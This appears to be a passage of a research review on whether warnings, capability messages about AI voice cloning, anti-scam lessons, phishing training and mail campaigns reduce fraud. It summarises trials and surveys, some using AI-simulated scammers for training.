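Joan already relies on recognizing her son's voice as a precaution, and she believes it works. A message that software can copy his voice would weaken that belief, which may matter more than whether the message frightens her.

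### What experiments on other risks found

In a meta-analysis, Sheeran and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments that raised people's sense of risk. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* reports that the meta-analysis found small but statistically significant effects on both intentions and behaviour. The effects were larger when the experiments also strengthened people's belief that the precaution works and that they could take it. They were largest when experiments raised both of these beliefs together with the perceived likelihood and severity of the harm and the emotions attached to it.

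The pooled experiments are good evidence for Rogers and Witte, because experiments can show that one thing causes another. In the household study, however, people who saw more risk from hazards at home were no more likely to intend to remove them, whatever they believed about their ability to do so. That study is weaker evidence because it only compared people's existing beliefs.

Research on vaccination shows that risk messages can have only modest effects. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* pooled 29 interventions and found that they raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations. The average person who received a message would therefore perceive more risk than about 56% of people who did not. The pooled effect on intentions to get vaccinated was 0.14 and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.35).

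The estimated effects on beliefs and intentions are almost the same size, and the estimate for intentions is less precise, so this is not evidence that the messages changed beliefs but not intentions. The messages were also incomplete by Witte's standard. Of the 18 studies in the wider review, 13 neither measured nor tried to change people's beliefs about the precaution.

Few researchers check what people do after seeing a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In it, people saw a flipchart about tetanus either with or without a frightening element, and vaccine uptake was the same with both.

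Evidence across other health topics is more favourable. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis of fear appeals based on Witte's model that found positive effects on behaviour. But fear appeals are still disputed. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics think they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, while defenders think they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Public bodies also disagree, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in favour and the Drug Free Action Alliance against.

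*When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with almost 1,500 people that compared several computer security warnings, varying how threatening and prominent they were. The most threatening and prominent version produced slightly more fear and slightly stronger intentions to act than the mildest one, but it did not significantly change how vulnerable people felt. People can therefore find a warning alarming without concluding that the danger applies to them, as comparative optimism would lead one to expect.

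The health findings probably apply better to agreeing on a code word than to calling back on a known number. Agreeing on a code word is much like booking a vaccination, since a family can do it once, in a calm moment, soon after hearing the message. To call back, someone has to remember the advice weeks or months later, while they are frightened and a stranger is telling them not to hang up.

### Telling people what AI can imitate

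Kirk's earlier experiment found that Scottish listeners tended to assume voices were human, mainly when they heard the Dundee dialect. Kirk's explanation is that people who rarely hear technology speak like them don't expect that it can. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (Kirk, 2026) tested whether a short text could correct that expectation. MINDSET stands for Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology.

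In Quinn's *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, participants read a text and then sorted voices into "human" and "AI". The experiments used AI-enhanced Dundee voices, as did an earlier version of the task, for which Kirk (2024) recorded men's natural voices and also gave each man a new AI voice.

The first experiment had 150 participants. The materials Kirk posted include a "positive" and a "negative" text about AI's capabilities, and the negative one presumably covers what AI does badly. Participants answered "human" significantly less often after a text about how authentically AI can reproduce Scottish accents and dialects. The report's term for this kind of text is a capability message, because it describes what AI can now imitate without necessarily telling people to be careful.

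The second experiment, with another 150 people, tested a plain warning about the risks of AI deception, both alone and combined with the capability message. Only the combined version had a measurable effect.

Kirk told Quinn that warning people to be careful "does nothing". The result doesn't support a claim that strong, because an experiment with 150 people divided into groups could easily miss a small effect. The second experiment also can't show whether the warning added anything to the capability message, because its posted materials don't include the capability message on its own. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person who thinks AI sounds robotic and American will trust a caller with a Dundee accent, however careful she is.

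### More suspicion, but no better hearing

Accounts of these experiments seem to disagree about whether the messages helped people tell real voices from AI ones. Quinn writes that the messages nearly doubled recognition of synthetic voices, but Abertay University, where Kirk works, says they made listeners more cautious but no better at telling the voices apart.

Both statements can be true if the message changed response bias but not sensitivity. Like Tom in the previous section, listeners would then catch more AI voices only because they were more willing to doubt any voice. Quinn's figure includes the increase in AI voices caught, but not any increase in real voices mistaken for AI.

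Some invented but realistic numbers show how much a message could increase doubt about real voices. Suppose that listeners have the d′ of 0.20 that Ivory and colleagues found for cloned voices, and that they doubt 25% of AI voices before the message. They will also doubt about 19% of real voices. If the message raises the share of AI voices they doubt to 50% without making listeners better at telling AI voices from real ones, they will doubt about 42% of real voices. Assuming they hear equal numbers of each, they will wrongly doubt about 23 more real people for every 25 additional AI voices they catch.

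Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people do when they have doubts. A false alarm does little harm if Joan calls her son back, but much more if she refuses to believe him when he really has crashed his car. If a capability message doesn't include the next step, she has to decide how to respond on her own.

The experiments also differ from a scam call, so it is hard to predict how the messages would affect behaviour during one. As in the earlier listening tests, participants judged strangers' voices and knew that some were fake. They also judged the voices soon after reading the message. Kirk was mainly interested in a different danger, that a caller with a local accent could sound like someone from the local bank branch. Kirk told Quinn that criminals may not have used this approach yet.

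### Tests of what people give away

Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, tested warnings on visitors to a shopping district in the Netherlands. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access. The researchers asked some visitors questions meant to bring its dangers to mind and warned some not to disclose personal information. They then asked for details a criminal might want.

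In the study by Junger and colleagues, 79.1% of the whole sample gave an email address, and 43.5% gave nine digits of their 18-digit bank account number. Among those who shopped online, about nine in ten said what they had bought and from which shop. Neither the questions nor the warning reduced disclosure, and the study found signs that the warning increased it.

One possible reason is that a person who warns you about fraud seems unlikely to commit it. Criminals who pose as a bank's security team rely on the same impression. But the experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless against a more obvious threat. The shoppers were asked for only part of an account number, which is not enough to empty an account, and they may have decided, correctly, that the people asking were harmless.

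In a second Dutch experiment, described in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente. Each caller claimed that a malicious program on the researcher's computer was sending out spam, and offered to help remove it in two or three minutes. The caller then asked the researcher to open a link, enter their employee number, and download and run a file.

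Some departments had received a leaflet one or two weeks earlier. It explained, partly through stories, how phone scammers work, how to recognise them and what to do. Staff also received a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." This was a fairly complete message by Witte's standard, since it described both a threat and a response.

| Group | People called | Ran the program |
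|---|---|---|
| No material recalled | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| Material received one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Material received two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The numbers are too small to support the apparent sharp drop in the material's effect, from very strong at one week to none after that. If two more people in the one-week group had run the program, that group's rate would have been 27%.

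A bigger problem is that Bullée and colleagues counted anyone who couldn't remember the material as part of the control group. They had directed the campaign at two-thirds of the potential participants, but only 22 of the 48 participants ended up in the two groups that had received it, so some of the 26 controls had probably been given the leaflet and forgotten it. People who remember a leaflet about scams may be more careful anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit after one week.

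That problem can't explain the two-week result. Everyone in that group remembered the material when the researchers asked afterwards, yet more than half had done what the caller wanted. People can evidently remember a warning when asked about it but not think of it during a call. Bullée and colleagues suggest that some staff may have paid little attention because they thought the advice was for more vulnerable people.

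*Psychological manipulation*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reaches a similar conclusion based on work on social engineering. It concludes that awareness training makes people less likely to fall for a scam, but only for a short time, and that repeating the same message is not a solution.

### Prompts to think differently

A message can try to change how people think about an offer instead of telling them about a danger. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, with 701 Americans recruited online. Participants read a letter saying they had won $500,000 and needed to call an "activation number" to claim it.

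The experiment drew on the idea that people store information both as exact details and as a gist. Someone who dwells on the details may be impressed by the prize and the deadline, while someone who thinks about the gist may see a stranger offering money for nothing. The researchers asked half the participants to concentrate on the letter's details and the other half to imagine describing the letter to friends or family in a sentence or two.

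The instruction made no statistically significant difference to people's willingness to call, which averaged 3.51 in the gist group and 3.78 in the detail group on a scale from 1 to 7. The gist group rated the offer as slightly riskier, and fewer of them thought the letter was genuine (22% compared with 29%), but these differences were also uncertain. The data fit a true difference in willingness of anywhere from zero to about 0.6 points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

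The study also had no group without instructions, so it can't show how either instruction compares with reading the letter without one. It found that people who already agreed with principles such as "better safe than sorry" were less willing to call. A long-held rule may work differently from a one-off instruction, or cautious people may be more likely to endorse cautious rules.

Across all participants, about 75% said the letter was a scam, yet 43% were willing to call, so at least 18% gave both answers. Some may have changed their minds, because they answered questions about scams and fraud after saying whether they would call and before judging the letter. Others may have thought a phone call could do no harm, but scammers use such calls to find people who will respond, and then ask them for money.

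Commonwealth Bank tested a more direct kind of prompt in an experiment with 1,126 Australian employees, managers and business owners, who judged whether realistic workplace emails were genuine (*Smarter than your boss?*, 2026). The bank randomly assigned them to different conditions, some with time pressure and some with prompts to pause, verify the information or ask for advice. This is a good design for finding which prompt works best, but the press release gives no results for any of them.

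Its headline figures come from participants' accounts of scams at work, not from the experiment. Seventy-six percent of employees said they had spotted a scam aimed at their workplace in time to prevent it, compared with 53% of managers. The bank also found high stress in 59% of the organisations where scams had succeeded and in 38% of those where they had failed. Stress may make people careless, but people who have just lost their employer's money are also likely to remember the workplace as stressful.

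Among people who had avoided a workplace scam, 68% said that spotting warning signs had saved them and 47% credited training. In CommBank's separate survey of the public, remembering advice or warnings was among the most common ways people had avoided a scam. These answers suggest that some warnings help, but they can't show how often, because they leave out people who remembered the same advice and lost money anyway.

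### From doubting a voice to checking it

A capability message can prevent a loss only if the listener thinks of it during the call, doubts the voice, checks who is calling and then refuses to pay. Kirk's experiments tested the second step, doubting the voice. Bullée's call suggests that many people fail at the first step, and other evidence shows that doubt doesn't always lead to a check.

Among scam victims aged 65 and over, 22% told CommBank that they had suspected something was wrong but went ahead anyway. One older customer had doubts about a cryptocurrency scheme she found through an advertisement, but she kept investing because the scammers had already returned some of her money. A message about AI would have done little for her, because she already had doubts and the returned money had eased them.

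Doubting that a voice is human may also matter less in some scams than in others. *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026), an article from the phone security company SecureLogix, summarises research in which persuasive words, rather than how human the caller sounded, led people to comply. That is plausible for a call from a supposed bank, since real companies also use automated voices. In a distress call, though, the victim relies on the voice to identify the caller. If Sharon Brightwell had doubted that the crying woman was her daughter, she would have had no reason to pay for bail.

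This is also why the message should be about a particular person's voice rather than AI in general. Experience with AI doesn't seem to be a substitute for such a message. In a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* found that people who often used AI systems were no better at identifying AI voices than people who had never used such systems.

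Campaigners might make a capability message more vivid by playing a cloned voice, to convince people that they can't trust their ears. *Warning*, the earlier study by Mai's team, found that hearing examples barely improved detection, but a demonstration could still make people trust their ears less, which a test of accuracy would measure poorly. A mother who hears software speak in her own son's voice might learn more than she would from any number of strangers' voices.

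Statistics are less promising, because people in the phishing experiments by Cox and colleagues largely failed to apply base rates to themselves. People could also fail to apply a victim's story to themselves if the victim is easy to dismiss. Someone who pictures scam victims as lonely widows might learn more from the story of Gary Schildhorn, the lawyer who almost paid.

The evidence favours a message such as "Software can now copy your son's voice, including his accent. If he calls and needs money, hang up and ring his usual number." The first sentence corrects a belief, as Kirk's message did. The second adds a precaution, as Rogers and Witte would recommend, and tells people when to use it, so they don't have to become suspicious first. Kirk's task could not have tested whether the second sentence helps, because participants only sorted voices.

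To measure the message's effect, researchers would need to stage distress calls. Families could agree months in advance to take part in a study of phone scams, and one member could secretly provide a recording of their voice. The researchers would send some families the full message, some only its first or second sentence, and some nothing. Weeks later, they would call in the relative's cloned voice, stop before any money moved, and record who hung up and called back. The call could cause distress, so an ethics committee might insist on a milder story than a car crash or a kidnapping.

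The study would also have to be much larger than the one by Bullée and colleagues, who called 48 people in all. In the fake government agency experiment by Yu and colleagues, 16.4% of participants went along with the approach. If a message cut that share to 10%, researchers would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

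## Does teaching people about scams protect them, and for how long?

Lessons about scams make people better at recognising scams in tests days or weeks later. In the best trials, this happens without making them more suspicious of genuine messages. The benefit fades within months unless people get a reminder. It is also much smaller in workplace trials, where researchers send employees fake phishing emails without telling them when. None of these trials measured money saved or tested people with a clone of a relative's voice.

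A lesson usually takes a few minutes and explains how scammers work, so it could succeed where a one-line warning fails. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets a lesson, so they can attribute later differences to it. If a trial tests people only on scams, researchers can't tell whether the lesson improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious of everything. Some trials measure quiz scores, some measure what people say they would do, and a few measure what people actually did.

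### How inoculation works

Several of the newer lessons draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. According to the theory, people who have practised answering a weak version of a persuasive message will resist a stronger version later. The method is to warn people that someone may try to manipulate them, show them a weakened example of the attempt, and have them practise refuting it.

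Suppose a trainer tells Joan, the invented mother, that someone may try to panic her by imitating her son. A plain warning would end there, but Joan then hears a mild version of such a call, in which a young man says he has had a small accident, needs some money and doesn't want anyone else to know. She has to say what is wrong with the request and what she would do next, which is to ring her son's usual number.

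Some trainers teach people about manipulation techniques, such as false urgency, instead of particular scams. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) argue in *ShieldUp!* that scams change quickly but their techniques stay much the same, so someone who can spot false urgency in a fake job offer should also spot it in a fake delivery notice. The trials only partly support this.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

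*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the best-designed trials, with 1,976 adults from a US probability panel. One group watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, another read the same information as text, and a third got no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving something away so the target feels obliged.

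Participants then read three investment pitches. Burke and colleagues had adapted two from real frauds and copied the third from a large brokerage firm. The table shows how likely participants said they were to invest, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Group | Fraudulent pitches | Genuine pitch |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text lesson | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video lesson | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Without a lesson, people liked the frauds slightly more than the genuine investment. Both lessons reversed that preference. Interest in the frauds fell much more than interest in the genuine investment, so most of the effect came from better judgement and only a little from general suspicion. People without a lesson put the chance of losing money at 29% for the frauds and 32% for the genuine investment. Those who had just had a lesson put it at about 55% and 36%.

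This was an easy test in one respect, because the fraudulent pitches used the techniques the lesson had just described. Participants were also only saying what they would do with imaginary money. Someone who says they wouldn't invest may do so after talking with a friendly adviser for three weeks.

In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) tested whether practice in spotting scams helps people more than reading advice. Their interactive lesson took about four and a half minutes and used six messages that appeared to come from the US Social Security Administration, three real and three fake. Participants guessed whether each message was real, learned the answer, and then saw tips laid over the message, such as hovering over a link to see where it leads. Other groups read the same tips without the practice, the agency's existing warnings, or material about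 internet addiction.

Days later, 712 people judged 12 messages, seven fake and five real. Those who had practised got 8.9 right on average, compared with 8.1 for those who had read about internet addiction. Neither the written tips nor the agency's warnings made a measurable difference. Burke's text lesson may have looked more effective partly because participants took the test immediately after reading it.

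On average, the people who had practised accepted fewer fakes (1.81 of seven, compared with 2.24 in the internet-addiction group) and wrongly rejected fewer real messages (1.26 of five, compared with 1.65). These averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3, compared with 0.9, with almost no bias towards answering "real" or "fake" in either group. Kirk's messages about Scottish voices, by contrast, seem to have made listeners more doubtful without making them better at telling real from fake. Robb and Wendel gave people something to check, and half of their practice messages were genuine.

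The skill carried over to emails that appeared to come from Amazon and the Red Cross, but not to text messages, which makes sense because texts have no email header to inspect. The test included only two texts, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that lessons about emails will help much with phone calls.

In a second study, Robb and Wendel tested 533 people in a working email program two weeks after the lesson. Those who had practised judged 5.4 of eight emails correctly, compared with 4.7 in the control group, and opened about twice as many email headers. This is better evidence than a quiz score alone, because it shows people using a check they had learned. But the researchers had asked them to look for fraudulent messages, a prompt people don't get when a real scam arrives.

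Small changes to an email program can matter as much as training. When Robb and Wendel showed senders' full addresses in the message list, participants found the fake emails very easy to spot, and written tips worked about as well as practice. They tested this version on an unrepresentative sample.

Roy and colleagues' trial is closest to inoculation in the full sense. They assigned 3,000 people in India to play a scam game for about 15 minutes, view ordinary awareness videos and safety tips for about 10 minutes, or play an unrelated game. Players of the scam game faced increasingly difficult simulated scams and got an explanation of the scammer's techniques after each one. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers.

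People who played the scam game improved the most at identifying scams, and people who watched the videos improved less. The game took five minutes longer, which may explain some of the difference. Both groups also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. Honest shops also use deadlines and free gifts, so people who learn to distrust these techniques will sometimes distrust honest shops.

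People can learn about fraud without becoming distrustful. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) found that lessons for very small businesses in Nigeria improved their knowledge of fraud and raised their trust in digital financial services.

### Practising with an AI scammer

Language models can cheaply simulate a scammer for people to practise on. *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 846 Chinese undergraduates. Some faced a simulated fraudster with a synthetic voice and a face, through an interface that could imitate a phone call. The program pressured the student for about five exchanges, then dropped the role and explained how it had tried to win their trust. The other students read official material about the same type of fraud.

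The students who had faced the simulated fraudster scored higher on an eight-question test. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but in a sample this large, a p-value this close to 0.05 generally means a small effect. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasted. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether students who understood the fraud would hang up on a scammer who sounded like their sister.

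In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 144 Chinese adults aged 50 and over, more than half of them in their fifties, using text chat rather than calls. All the participants first read the same material about fraud. Some then chatted with an AI scammer, some tried to talk an AI victim out of paying, some read a scam conversation, and the rest did nothing further.

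Participants then read new fraud cases and picked out the scammer's tricks from a list. People who had faced the scammer or helped the victim did better than those who had only read the material, and the helpers scored highest on average. There was no significant difference in how confident people felt about identifying fraud.

Helping may have worked best because the helpers saw more of the tricks. All three planned tricks came up in 90% of their conversations, but in only 35% of the conversations with the scammer. In 29 of the 66 conversations with the scammer, participants made it clear that they weren't interested, and the chat ended early. That is the right response to a real scammer, but it meant that they saw fewer of the tricks. A better exercise would count an early exit as a success and then show the person what would have come next.

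People who think scams happen to others may also be more willing to learn how to protect a friend than how to protect themselves. Deng and colleagues cite an AARP field experiment in which people who advised others against telemarketing fraud became less susceptible to it themselves.

Deng and colleagues tested participants only on scams, so their results can't show whether people became too suspicious of, for example, a real investment adviser. The researchers left out genuine cases on purpose because they wanted to measure whether people could name the tricks. The test did discourage indiscriminate answers, since people who ticked every trick on the list would have lost marks.

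### Training at work

Workplace phishing tests come closer to real scams, because employees don't know which email is the test. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group.

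Training lowered the share of employees who clicked on a test email by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Many of them had ignored several emails before clicking on one, so an employee who passed one test could still fail a later one.

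Most employees got very little training. Only those who clicked saw a training page. More than half of the visits to these pages lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees finished the lesson in 24% of them. The 15,332 visits therefore produced about 3,700 completed lessons among nearly 16,000 employees over eight months. The trial shows that this programme achieved little, but it is weaker evidence of how well the lesson works for people who pay attention to it.

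Employees who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who had received one and not finished it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because employees who finished a page of plain text showed no such advantage. But the interactive lesson took more work to finish. Employees had to answer every question, whereas they could scroll to the end of the text and press a button, so those who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful people to begin with.

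Clicks are a better measure than quiz answers or stated intentions because they show what employees did. But the trial didn't measure how employees treated genuine emails, so an employee who stopped clicking on links altogether would have counted as a success, even if they missed a message about a patient.

Other workplace trials have also been disappointing. In their review, Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a later study by the same team, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing another test. A third trial found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees.

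Laboratory studies have usually given better results, probably because volunteers sit through the lesson. In one study, they spent 15 minutes on it. Members of the public who are offered lessons will probably behave more like the hospital staff, particularly if they don't think a scammer could fool them.

### How long the benefit lasts

The table shows how much of the benefit remained at different times after training. The results are not on a common scale, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly the benefit fades.

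| Trial | Time since the last lesson | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Wendel | About 3.5 days | 1.1 more of 12 messages correct |
| Robb and Wendel | About 11.5 days | 0.56 more of 12 messages correct |
| Robb and Wendel, second study | About 4 weeks | Not statistically significant |
| Roy and colleagues | 21 days | Still better at identifying scams |
| Deng and colleagues | About a month | No significant difference between groups |
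| Burke and colleagues, one lesson | 6 months | None that they could detect |
| Burke and colleagues, lesson and reminder | 3 months | Interest in frauds 0.55 points lower |

Burke and colleagues' six-month test shows most clearly how the effect of a lesson fades. People who had taken a single lesson rated the fraudulent pitches at 5.6 or 5.7, almost the same as the 5.8 from people who had taken none. But half of those who took a lesson were also due a reminder after three months, in whichever form they hadn't seen before. This group rated the frauds at 5.2 and was not measurably less interested in genuine investments.

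The reminder preserved about a quarter of the original effect, but people who had received it still found the frauds more attractive than the genuine investments, which they rated at 4.6. On a five-question test of how to check an investment, 43% of people without a lesson answered every question correctly, and the reminder raised that share by about nine percentage points.

It isn't clear whether the reminder worked because it was a second lesson or because it was more recent. The people who got it took the test three months after their last lesson, while everyone else took it after six. The effect of a single lesson might also have lasted three months, but Burke and colleagues had no group that could show this. Either way, the result suggests that people need to hear the advice again within a few months.

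The benefit also went mainly to people with higher scores for cognitive ability. Among the third of participants with the lowest scores, the reminder had almost no effect. Six months later, those in this group who had read only the text were less likely than untrained people to expect a loss from the frauds. The video didn't have this effect. Perhaps the text readers remembered the attractive promises but forgot that the lesson had described them as warning signs, though this is only a guess.

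Roy and colleagues' follow-up is more encouraging. After 21 days, participants were still better at identifying scams, and their extra suspicion of genuine offers had gone. However, their design shows a follow-up only for people who had played the scam game or watched the awareness videos. Without a follow-up of the third group, nobody can tell how much of the lasting improvement came from taking a similar test several times.

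In Deng and colleagues' study, the trained groups lost their advantage over the control group after a month, but the training may not have worn off. The trained groups scored about as well as before, while the control group scored slightly better than it had the first time. Only 84 of the 144 participants came back, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Yearly training looks much too infrequent. UC San Diego Health required every employee to take a security course once a year, and Ho and colleagues found no sign that people who had just taken it clicked on phishing links less often than people who had taken it many months earlier. The comparison was not randomised, but it is fairer than most because the date of the course depended largely on when each person had joined. The result could mean that the course had a constant effect all year or no effect at all. No effect seems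 more likely, given how quickly training fades elsewhere.

Advice about a specific scam may be easier to remember when that scam arrives. Burke and colleagues cite a study in which researchers phoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular schemes. Two to four weeks later, the victims were better at resisting telemarketing pitches, especially for the scheme they had heard about. However, people who have lost money before may listen more closely to warnings than others do. The finding is a reason to teach people the relative-in-trouble story used in distress calls, along with the general techniques.

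### What surveys add

Unlike laboratory studies, surveys of victims can reach thousands of people who have faced real scammers, but they are much worse at showing what protected those people.

*In their own words* (2023) uses a survey of 2,864 people in the Netherlands to compare victims of fraud with people who had avoided an attempt. Of those who had avoided one, 69% said they had recognised the fraud from what they knew about it. Fewer than 8% had looked for more information, for example by asking someone else or searching online. People who relied on knowledge were less than half as likely to be victims, while those who used any other strategy, including looking for information, were more likely to be victims.

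The survey doesn't show that checking is dangerous. It asked people who had escaped why they hadn't fallen for the fraud, but it asked victims what, in hindsight, might have prevented it. Victims most often named seeking information, presumably because many of them hadn't done it. The answer "I recognised it as fraud" also nearly restates the fact that the fraud failed. And people who recognise a scam at once have no need to check, so those who do check are probably facing more convincing scams.

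DeLiema found a similar link between knowledge and protection in a survey of 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. According to the FINRA Foundation, people who hadn't known about the scam beforehand were more likely to respond and lose money, as were lonely people and those who thought the scammer seemed official. Prior knowledge probably does help, but people who lost money may also be more inclined to say they had never heard of the scam.

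*Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) links vulnerability to how well people think they can recognise AI content and how much effort they put into verifying messages. The evidence is very thin. Only 31 people answered the survey, nearly all of them Nigerian professionals whom Oluwasanya reached through personal contacts. The estimated effect of AI literacy was large but not statistically significant (p = 0.141).

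The way Oluwasanya measured vulnerability is a more serious problem. The score combines worry about scams, recent scam attempts, low confidence in recognising AI and low effort at verification. Making more effort to verify messages therefore lowers the score by definition, whether or not it protects people. The study didn't measure whether anyone had lost money. Worry also raises the score, although it might lead people to check.

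Knowledge may matter less than psychological well-being in protecting older people from scams. In *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, DeLiema and Sur (2022) used repeated measurements of older Americans to simulate how improving either their well-being or their health and financial literacy would affect their susceptibility to scams over seven years. Better well-being reduced susceptibility more than better literacy did. Even a 10% improvement made a significant difference, whatever a person's income or education.

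This fits the finding about loneliness, since people with friends and a sense of purpose may be less drawn to a stranger who offers affection. But nobody in the study received help with their well-being, and the simulation only shows what would follow if the links in the data were causal. If the early stages of dementia make people both unhappier and easier to deceive, improving their well-being would protect them less than the simulation predicts. A 10% gain in well-being may also be much harder to achieve than a 10% gain in literacy, because it could take years of companionship rather than a short course.

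## Do public campaigns reduce fraud?

Some campaigns reduce fraud, at least for a few months and among people who have already lost money. In the best trial, a series of mailings from the US Postal Inspection Service cut the share of past victims who paid a scammer again by about five percentage points. The evidence for campaigns aimed at the whole public is much weaker, because their organisers mostly measure how many people saw or remembered the message, and national fraud totals can't show what a campaign achieved.

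### Letters to people who had already paid

In a typical mail scam, a scammer writes to tell someone they have won a prize and asks for a fee to release it. The Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes that use the US mail, intercepts some of the replies. It later sends each envelope back to the victim with a "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that used the return addresses on these envelopes.

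One group of households got only the returned envelope. A second group also got a letter from the Inspection Service. The letter explained that the household had sent mail to an address under investigation and that criminals had probably added the household's details to a shared list. It also explained how to recognise the next scam. A third group got the letter and five other items between late March and early May 2023. The other items included a newspaper with other victims' stories, a brochure about how scammers spend the money, and a card thanking the reader for being a "Fraud Fighter".

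For four months, inspectors looked for new payment envelopes from the same addresses. The trial therefore measured whether people sent money to real scammers, which is much better evidence than a quiz score or a click. The table shows the share of households that sent money.

| Households | Returned envelope only | One letter | Letter and five other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,253) | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
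| Long-term victims (1,682) | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Other repeat victims (297) | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| One known payment (274) | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The long-term victims were households that also appeared in the customer databases of scammers who operated between 1999 and 2018.

In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the full set of mailings reduced repeat payments by 5.1 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to nine or ten. A single letter reduced repeat payments by 2.4 points, but that could be due to chance. More mailings may work better than one, but the trial doesn't establish this because the 2.7-point difference between one letter and the full set could also be due to chance.

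In relative terms, about 18% fewer households paid again. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a 22.4% reduction, but the counts in the full account of the trial support the lower figure.

The mailings probably saved a smaller share of the money. Among long-term victims, the share of households that sent exactly one new envelope was 17.7% without any mailings and 11.7% with the full set. The share that sent three or more was almost the same, at 9.1% and 8.7%. Frequent payers supplied most of the revenue in the old customer databases, where the 9% of victims who had paid more than 20 times accounted for 62% of it.

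Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The researchers had planned to follow households for six months to a year, but the Inspection Service lost the contractor who monitored outgoing mail at JFK Airport and couldn't replace them. Households in the third group were still receiving mailings during part of the four months of data, so only about two and a half months cover the period after the last mailing.

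### Why might the mailings have worked?

The letter was about an envelope the reader had mailed. Someone who thinks scams happen to other people can ignore a poster more easily than a letter like that. An older experiment also suggests that warning people helps when criminals have already targeted them. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes how volunteers for the AARP Foundation phoned 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call sheets. The people they warned were less susceptible to a fake sales pitch within the next five days than the people they asked about television.

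The official sender may have helped too, but every mailing came from the Inspection Service, so the trial can't show how much. A few recipients worried that the letter itself was fake.

The extra mailings also differed from the letter in content. They presented the reader as someone helping to catch criminals, and the researchers avoided the word "victim" in case it threatened people's self-image and made them reject the advice. The researchers had originally planned to send one group only the letter and the first brochure, but they dropped that group because they had far fewer addresses than they expected.

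Many people may not have taken in the letter. In a survey four months later, about a third of respondents in the two groups remembered it. (The researchers' text gives a figure of about 60%, but their table shows that this is the share who did not remember it.) The mailings were not addressed by name, so some survey respondents may never have opened them.

The most important limit is that three-quarters of the households were long-term victims, and enough of them kept paying for a modest effect to be visible. Among households with only one known payment, eight paid again in the group that got no mailings and six in each of the other groups, which is too few to show anything. Most public campaigns are about people who have never responded to a scam, younger people, and scams that arrive by phone, text or social media. Langton and DeLiema (2025) say in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter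 counter-messaging campaign* that researchers still need to test the approach on all of these.

### One bank's warning to its customers

Jensen and colleagues used a bank's records of real fraud to study a broader warning. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking system. The message warned them about callers posing as the bank, the police or the tax authorities, and told them to hang up and ring the bank if a caller asked for personal details.

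The bank's age limit let the researchers compare customers just over 40 with those just under 40, and see how fraud changed in the two age groups after the message. They used data on 247 customers who had lost money to fraud in the six months before or after the message, and 1,200 who had not. They found no statistically significant effect in any of their models. Fraud rose more among the over-40s after the warning, though this may be because criminals began to target older customers.

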